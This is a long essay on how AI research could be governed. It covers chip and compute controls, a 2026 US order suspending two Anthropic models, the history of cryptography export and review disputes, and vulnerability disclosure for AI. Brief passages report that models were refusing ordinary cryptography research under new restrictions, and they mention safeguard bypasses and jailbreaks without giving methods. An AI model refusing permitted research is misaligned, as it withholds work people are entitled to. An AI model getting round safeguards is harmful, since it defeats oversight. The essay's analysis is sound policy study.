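Some arithmetic shows how much hardware a large training run takes. If a run needs C operations and lasts t seconds, and each chip can perform f operations per second but achieves only a fraction u of that in practice, the number of chips required is

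N = C / (f × u × t)

California's main duties for AI developers begin at 10²⁶ training operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Finishing a 10²⁶-operation training run in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of that speed. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Stanford HAI multiplies chip power by about 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. The data centre would therefore need roughly 50 megawatts, which would make it hard to hide.

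It would be much harder to know what every such building was doing. By the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, enough for nearly 600 of these runs at once. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. With the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues estimated, the same performance would take about 3,900 chips.

TSMC could refuse to make chips for a customer, but it cannot tell whether a particular chip will train a dangerous model or recommend films. Cloud companies are better placed to find out. They know who is renting thousands of chips and for how long, and they can cut a customer off. But some of them, including Google, also build frontier models, so they would be policing their competitors. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider that could cut it off.

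The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on the measure that Stanford HAI (2026) uses. This shows that a country can stay close to the frontier under the restrictions, but not that they failed, because Chinese companies might have done even better with more chips. Huawei's share of the world's AI computing power is small but growing, and the United States will have less leverage if China can make enough good chips of its own.

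### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could not practically sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers that night. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls intended to protect national security. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, this was the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model itself rather than to hardware.

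The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the weaknesses the model had found were minor and that rival models could find them too. Another possible reason emerged later, when a senator said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. This happened in an authorised test on 11 June, under simulated conditions.

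The government relaxed the order in two stages. Two weeks after issuing it, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the department told Anthropic on 30 June that neither model needed an export licence any longer, even for "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

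With one letter, US officials took two leading Anthropic models away from the public and barred some of the company's own researchers from using them. No conference or professional body could have done anything comparable. But the order could work only because Anthropic had never published the models' weights, and it did not cover rival models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government separately asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

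Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. It had an obvious commercial interest in objecting to the order, but its complaint about process is fair, because outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified without knowing what the danger was.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website, an app or an API. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules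 and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The Chinese draft and the American order treat access in nearly opposite ways. The American officials counted letting a foreigner use the model as an export. Under the Chinese draft, a foreigner could send a restricted model any number of requests, and the controls would apply only when the technology itself went abroad. That makes sense if the main aim is to keep technology from competitors, but China's commerce ministry says it also wants to prevent misuse. The draft would do little to stop a foreign criminal from using a dangerous model through an API. It also exempts public technology, so it would not cover the many Chinese open-weight models that people abroad have already downloaded.

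### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Neither the United States nor China can control the other's laboratories, so any limit on both would need an agreement. The most recent attempt was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

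The companies' signatures matter more than the governments'. OpenAI and Anthropic together produced 26 of the 95 notable models in 2025, while France and Canada had one each. Shared warnings could also be useful without China or Google, because a company that learns how a rival's model failed can check its own. The Paris Call is much less useful for restraint, since each signatory can decide for itself when testing is appropriate.

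Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Unlike the Paris Call, the UN includes both the United States and China, but its Secretary-General can only ask countries to act. A framework with real oversight would require both countries to let outsiders examine work that they treat as a matter of national security.

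### Control without scientific consensus

Governments and companies hold nearly all of the stronger means of controlling the field. Researchers run the conferences, but even NeurIPS is subject to American law and depends on Chinese institutions that decide how much its papers count.

Supporters of hardware controls can argue that the field's international spread matters less than it seems. Frontier training still needs tens of thousands of rare chips, and a handful of companies in a few countries make them. Governments could require data centres to report large training runs, or make access to new chips conditional on inspection, without the agreement of the world's researchers, just as nuclear inspections do not require agreement among physicists.

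This is a good reply for the next few years of frontier training, but it is weaker for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The main obstacle is political, because the United States would have to accept limits on its own companies, and China would have to accept inspections or remain unable to make enough chips for itself.

Hardware controls would also give power to governments rather than let researchers govern themselves. Physicists discovered after 1942 that a government strong enough to control their materials could also exclude them from decisions, and Anthropic's foreign employees briefly experienced something similar in June. Researchers would still have some influence, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity but need researchers to tell them which training runs are dangerous. The frontier company employees who signed the July 2026 statement were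 in effect asking a government to use a power they did not have themselves.

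## Cryptographers and government control of research, from the 1970s to 2026

Export orders work best on companies that keep their technology to themselves. Researchers who publish are harder to control, as the US government found when academics began to study cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Cryptographers needed no scarce material like uranium and very little equipment, so officials could control only their papers, grants and software.

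### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, which one of them might send by courier. That suited embassies but not strangers on a computer network. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way to agree on a key in public. Everyone knows a prime number p and another number g. One person picks a secret number a and sends A, while the other picks b and sends B:

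A = g^a mod p and B = g^b mod p

Here "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Each person then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret, and both get the same key:

B^a mod p = A^b mod p = g^(ab) mod p

If p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, they send 4 and 10, and both arrive at 18. An eavesdropper could work out such small secrets by trial and error, but nobody knew a practical way to find them when the prime had hundreds of digits.

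The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) account of the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but regarded their technique as classified anyway. Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSA feared foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or realise that their existing codes were weak. It also feared that published research might help them attack American codes, which stayed in service for decades. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing replacements to last until 2030.

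### Threats, secrecy orders and grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers. Meyer warned that publishing work on encryption might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had written on his own initiative.

Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, and its staff would not say. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told him that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. The lawyer thought a long court case would be harder on a student than on a professor, so the students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action.

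The government did act against some inventors. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. The order included no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled telephone calls. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

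Admiral Bobby Inman became the NSA's director on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He went to California to ask why academics cared about encryption, when the only buyers he knew of were governments and drug dealers. They told him that businesses would soon need it to protect their computers. Inman still wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research, but Congress and the Carter administration were trying to loosen military controls on trade. In 1979 he instead argued publicly that unrestrained publication endangered the country and appealed to researchers to cooperate.

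The agency also tried to control research through grants. It reviewed proposals sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of basic research, and approved one from Ronald Rivest of MIT. Rivest used the money to help invent RSA, which became one of the most widely used public-key systems. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal was too general for reviewers to spot the threat. In 1980 the agency objected to new proposals from Rivest and his co-inventor Leonard Adleman and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The NSF funded both men, but required Adleman to report any result that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision.

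In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared this with the restrictions on physicists at Los Alamos and on biologists under the gene-splicing guidelines. She wrote that mathematicians had been free from restraint until then. But the biologists had asked for guidelines themselves, from an agency whose main job was to support their research, whereas the NSA had a direct interest in other people's codes being weak.

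### How voluntary review worked

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered compulsory review of papers and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial:

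1. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to a journal.
2. It would promptly return each manuscript with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and explain them as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
4. Authors and journals could ignore the result.

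Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would be a step towards compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report when it asked for more power.

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It had raised security concerns about two of them, and both cases were settled to everyone's satisfaction. This suggests that the agency used the procedure sparingly, at least at first. It is weaker evidence that review could have stopped a dangerous paper, because taking part was voluntary. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Review also came rather late, while a journal was considering the manuscript, and Hellman pointed out that researchers would "give 100 talks" before submitting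 a paper. Cryptographers also lacked the reason to keep quiet that the war gave physicists in 1940, when Breit's committee reviewed fission papers.

The procedure lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it stopped working because people found so many uses for cryptography. The compulsory review Davida feared did not happen in the form he expected, but by then the government was using export law against some of the same work.

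Inman's fears also proved exaggerated. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had feared. He had also come to worry about thefts of American industrial secrets, and said he would now ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. Hellman admitted that during the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right. His side turned out to have the better argument, but researchers who could become famous by publishing have a personal interest in the decision and are no more neutral about it than a spy agency.

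### Weak standards and the Clipper chip

The NSA had more success with technical standards, because companies were reluctant to sell encryption that did not follow them. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks used for decades. The NSA wanted to cut its key from 64 bits to 48, and the agency and IBM compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all took 1/256 as much work as with 64 bits. Inman said publicly in 1979 that the agency had not tampered with the standard, but declassified documents later showed that this was misleading at best. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

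In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let government agencies hold spare keys. The chip attached to each conversation a field that officials with a warrant could use to recover the conversation's key. A receiving chip would not work unless the field had a valid 16-bit checksum, a short number that depends on the rest of the data.

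Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round this in 1994. A user could generate random fields and test them on their own chip until one happened to pass. Each attempt had a chance of 1 in 2^16, so it would take

2^16 = 65,536 attempts on average

The prototype Blaze tested took about 38 milliseconds per attempt, or roughly 42 minutes in all. The user could then have strong encryption with a field that was useless to the police.

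*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites Blaze's work as proof that government safeguards can weaken security. That is a little misleading, since the flaw let users escape surveillance and did not expose their calls to strangers. But Blaze did show that outside researchers could find a mistake that the country's best-funded code-makers had missed. Companies and security researchers opposed the chip, and the administration eventually abandoned it.

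### PGP and code as speech

American law classed encryption as a munition, so exporting encryption products or related technical information required a licence. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials had applied such restrictions even to talks at open scientific meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience.

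In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Somebody put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. US export rules on encryption software did not restrict printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

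Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code. The State Department told him the rules required a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it let officials prevent publication without adequate safeguards. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* never produced a binding ruling from a higher court.

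The government had begun to relax its rules in 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most retail encryption after a single review, and let people post public source code online if they notified the government. The court cases helped bring about these changes, as did software companies, which were losing foreign customers to competitors with stronger products.

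*Bernstein* offers limited help to people who publish AI models. The appeal judges stressed that cryptographers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another. They left open whether the protection for source code also covers the machine-readable version of a program. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no one can read in this way, though a lawyer could argue that researchers study and learn from them.

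### The HAWK attack

By 2026 the government was worrying about AI models that could do cryptographic research themselves. HAWK was an experimental digital signature scheme and a candidate to become a US standard. Digital signatures are used to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers, who included researchers at Leiden University, meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break RSA and Diffie–Hellman.

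On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Halving the strength of a scheme that takes 2^128 steps to break would leave 2^64 steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the people involved mostly managed the project and checked calculations, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, PostQuantum.com reports.

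Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so publishing the attack did no damage and kept a weak scheme out of use. Earlier candidates had failed in the same way, including one that researchers broke in about an hour on a laptop. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new ones.

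### The NSA's request in December 2026

The next discoveries affected codes already in use. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In the notice, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency referred to discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government and warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted messages to read once they could. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The usual modern version of Diffie and Hellman's method is based on elliptic curves.

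The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had also reported progress and that private talks had been going on since the summer. The labs had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every lab paused.

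OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December without mentioning a pause. In a joint statement, they confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

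This is fairly strict self-restraint, but outsiders have to take most of it on trust. For example, the companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but nobody can check this without the dates they are withholding.

Castro cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for some cryptography research, limits on what commercial AI users could do, and advance access to important findings. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the agency's request as a directive and notes that its legal authority is unclear. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the NSA denies trying to slow progress and says it is helping the labs protect their research and staff from foreign spies.

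### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of weaknesses, especially when people need time to fix them, but opposes slowing the research that finds them. She argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her position is common among cryptographers, and the HAWK case supports it.

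Her argument depends on how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. If a foreign lab is a few months behind, a pause mostly delays defenders. But if the search needs a model and an amount of compute that only two or three American companies have, a pause could delay attackers by years. Continuing the work might even help them, because they could steal a finished attack. The labs' separate discoveries suggest that others could repeat the work, although both labs had unusually capable unreleased models.

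The 1970s are also an imperfect guide because Diffie and Hellman published a better way to protect messages, while OpenAI and Anthropic found ways to weaken encryption that people were already using. Replacing that encryption takes years, and no replacement can protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

Cryptographers outside the labs have a more immediate complaint about Anthropic, which on 8 December banned customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that the new safeguards apply even to customers Anthropic has vetted for security work. Anthropic admits that the safeguards may block some legitimate research, including the design of new codes and work in number theory, but expects them to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions with its Opus models. That figure gives cryptographers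 little reassurance, because they are so few that the rule could disrupt most of their work and still affect a tiny share of sessions.

Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, fears that such rules would give the NSA the control over academic research that it has wanted for fifty years. He also expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small firms and universities won't get. He is openly angry in the essay, and he wrote it when the restrictions were new, so his claims about their long-term effects are predictions. But colleagues had already told him that models were refusing ordinary research requests that they would have accepted weeks earlier.

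### The five conditions in cryptography

| Condition | Voluntary review, from 1981 | Export disputes of the 1990s | AI labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Clear, with a few dozen researchers | Blurred, as programmers and companies joined in | Clear inside the labs, but not among their models' users |
| Shared norms | For publication, with some willingness to consult the NSA | Strongly for publication | For careful disclosure, but divided over slowing research |
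| Point of control | Federal grants and technical standards | National borders, which software crossed easily | The labs' models and computers |
| Say over use | Little after publication | Little after publication | Considerable while the labs keep their findings secret |
| Body that can decide and punish | The NSA and an appeal committee, without sanctions | The government, until it relaxed its rules | Each lab, under pressure from the NSA |

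Machine learning resembles cryptography in the 1990s in several ways. Researchers in both fields work on computers, their products are files that anyone can copy, and a rule in one country can send customers to a foreign rival. PGP's author lost control of the program, much as developers lose control of open-weight models.

The early review procedure would be harder to copy in machine learning. Wallerstein warned that it suited a field with fewer than 100 papers a year and a government agency that understood them. NeurIPS alone accepted about 80 times that number of papers in 2026. Publishing ciphers also turned out to help defenders more than attackers, whereas the balance in AI is disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that technology companies that signed an open letter in August expected AI to carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, but said that it was also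 giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

The biggest difference between cryptography in the 1970s and machine learning today is the need for compute. Hellman and his students could work without the NSA's approval, but nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of scarce chips. Cryptographers also become easier to control as they come to rely on these models. The NSA spent years trying to influence academic cryptography through grants, standards and export law. Anthropic restricted the use of its models for such research by changing its terms of use, which apply to every customer.

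## Vulnerability disclosure in computer security

When OpenAI and Anthropic reported cryptographic weaknesses to the government and withheld the details from the public, they followed a custom much older than either company. Computer security researchers developed this custom for flaws in ordinary software. Their field was large and required no license, and some of them were openly hostile to the companies whose products they examined.

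### How coordinated disclosure works

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program or device that an attacker could exploit. The vendor, meaning the company or group of volunteers that maintains the product, can usually correct it by releasing a small update called a patch. Somebody who publishes a vulnerability at once warns attackers as well as users. Somebody who keeps quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise:

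1. The finder checks that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the vendor. If the vendor does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator, an organisation that passes on reports and helps settle disputes.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the flaw.
3. A deadline runs, often 45 or 90 days from the report, while the vendor writes and tests a patch.
4. The vendor releases the patch, and an organisation in the CVE programme gives the flaw a public number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.
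5. The vendor and the finder publish a description, and the finder gets the credit. They may hold back technical details for a few more weeks while users install the patch.

If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway.

### From secrecy to a deadline

In November 1988 a student's program spread out of control across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The US Defense Department responded by funding a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre passed vulnerability reports to vendors and generally published nothing until a patch was available. Vendors therefore had little reason to hurry, and many people who found vulnerabilities came to believe that vendors were ignoring them.

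From 1993, people who found security flaws could publish them on Bugtraq, a mailing list where flaws were described in full, often with code to exploit them. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that criminals often knew about the flaws already and that vendors fixed only the flaws that embarrassed them. Opponents replied that the list helped people exploit flaws they could never have found themselves.

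CERT/CC moved closer to its critics' position in October 2000. Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that the centre would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could change the date in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already using the flaw. The centre still refused to publish code for exploiting flaws. ZDNet UK (2000) wrote that the change might end a fight that had lasted more than a decade.

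The argument continued, and in February 2002 two researchers tried to settle it with a formal standard. Steve Christey worked for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and Chris Wysopal had belonged to L0pht, a group of hackers known for publishing flaws in commercial software. Their *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002) proposed that vendors acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. Vendors could then ask the finder to withhold details for up to 30 more days.

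They submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, but withdrew it the next month (Fisher, 2002, *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*). The task force dealt with technical matters, not with how people should behave. That summer other researchers started Full-Disclosure, a mailing list with less moderation than Bugtraq. Many of the draft's ideas nevertheless reappeared in companies' policies, and an international standard on disclosure followed in 2014.

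Google made 90 days the best-known deadline. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release a patch, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had a patch on the way. By January 2020, according to Google, 97.7 per cent of the flaws that Project Zero reported were being fixed within the deadline. The field agrees that there should be a deadline but has not settled on its length, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days.

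### Whether publication speeds up patching

The case for a deadline assumes that vendors work faster when a flaw is public. Ashish Arora and three colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to see when vendors learned of each flaw, when it became public and when a patch came out. They then estimated the hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on day t if it has not yet done so. Publication made this chance nearly two and a half times as high:

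h(t, after publication) ≈ 2.5 × h(t, before publication)

For example, suppose that the daily chance of a patch is constant and that half of all secret flaws would get a patch within 60 days. If the flaws were public from the start, half would get a patch within about 24 days.

Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had published the flaw, which suggests that they took CERT/CC's warnings more seriously.

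The study could not randomize which flaws were published. People may have been more likely to publish flaws that criminals were already exploiting, which vendors would have hurried to patch anyway. Controlling for severity only partly solves this problem. But a second data set gave similar results, and the effect is probably too large to be due entirely to selection. The study may even understate the value of deadlines, because a vendor that expects publication on day 45 has a reason to hurry before then.

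### Why finders and vendors followed the rules

The threat to publish put pressure on vendors because any researcher who found a real flaw could carry it out alone. Szilard's 1939 plan, by contrast, failed when one laboratory refused to join. A researcher who publishes too early may hurt the vendor's users, but everyone else can keep following the custom.

Credit gave finders a reason to wait before disclosing a vulnerability publicly. Christey and Wysopal listed finders' possible motives as altruism, fame, marketing, curiosity, a wish to force a vendor to act, and malice. Under their draft, vendors had to credit finders who followed the procedure and could choose whether to credit those who didn't. Breit had made physicists a similar promise of credit in 1940.

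Companies later began paying people who reported flaws to them. Netscape did this for its web browser in 1995, and many large companies now run such "bug bounty" programmes. A finder who publishes a flaw without permission usually loses the reward. But governments and criminals also pay for flaws, sometimes much more, so bounties work best on people who would prefer to help the vendor.

People who find vulnerabilities also needed legal protection. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards, though a judge lifted it ten days later. Many companies now promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent private lawsuits.

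Governments have written parts of the custom into law, but only after researchers and vendors had followed it for years. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process, and US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

### Applying the procedure to AI

Sometimes the procedure works for AI with little change. In the summer of 2023, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found it could make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data. The team told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. Only one company had to act, and the team could prove the passages were real.

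Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a more general system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outside researchers would use a standard report form and follow common rules of conduct. AI companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise legal protection to researchers acting in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

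AI companies have not yet reached this point. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Policies that did address AI usually accepted reports of someone copying a model through its answers, but only 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and 17 per cent accepted reports of false statements by a model.

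Some of these exclusions are defensible, because a company that paid for every report of a false statement by a chatbot would soon have more reports than it could read. But Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, while vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. A company's reporting channel may therefore not cover the harm its AI system has caused someone.

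Some of the people behind the 2025 proposal have since built a tool for reporting flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The new tool lets a finder fill in one form and choose which companies, coordinators and databases receive it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

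### What counts as a flaw, and who can fix it

Cattell and colleagues explain why flaws are harder to confirm in AI models than in ordinary software. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so one missed email is almost no evidence of a flaw, but a reliable way past the filter would be worth reporting. Showing that a model is biased may require a large, fair sample of its answers. Companies also change the models they host without telling users, so an outsider may be unable to repeat a failure a week later. Cattell and colleagues suggest that developers state in more detail what each model is for, and that an independent panel decide disputed cases. Software disclosure worked without such a panel, partly because the person who found a flaw could usually settle a dispute by demonstrating it.

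Developers cannot patch a flaw in model weights that people have already downloaded, even when everyone agrees that it is a flaw. They can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one. Publishing the flaw after 90 days therefore tells attackers about a problem that nobody can fix. Users still need a warning, but researchers have more reason to withhold details permanently, and developers have more reason to invite outside testing before release.

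One flaw may also affect many firms. In 2023 researchers found a way around the safeguards of chatbots from several companies, and informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. When a flaw was in shared code, Christey and Wysopal's draft required a vendor to tell either the other vendors it knew were using that code or a coordinator. In AI those other vendors would often be a company's closest competitors, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies tell each other about flaws. Working out whom to tell is also harder, because models with no code or weights in common may share a weakness if their developers used similar training methods.

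Many harms have no single vendor. For example, nobody in the chain behind a deepfake can fix the problem alone. If a school's pupils hand in homework written by several chatbots, there may be no malfunction to report. A shared centre could collect evidence of such harms, but somebody would still have to decide what each company should do about them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

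In ordinary disclosure, a finder reports a flaw to the vendor and allows some time to fix it. In April 2026, Anthropic instead gave selected defenders a model that could find flaws for them, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it feared that the model would make large cyberattacks more likely.

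Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Paganini's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The independent developer Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) because he expected other models to catch up soon.

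Anthropic had to choose who counted as a defender. The early partners were mainly large American companies, and European organisations joined later. Partners signed confidentiality agreements, at their own request according to Tech Brew, which Anthropic later relaxed. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

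The head start lasted about five months, until an open-weight Chinese model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks. Defenders had not finished by then. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
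| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

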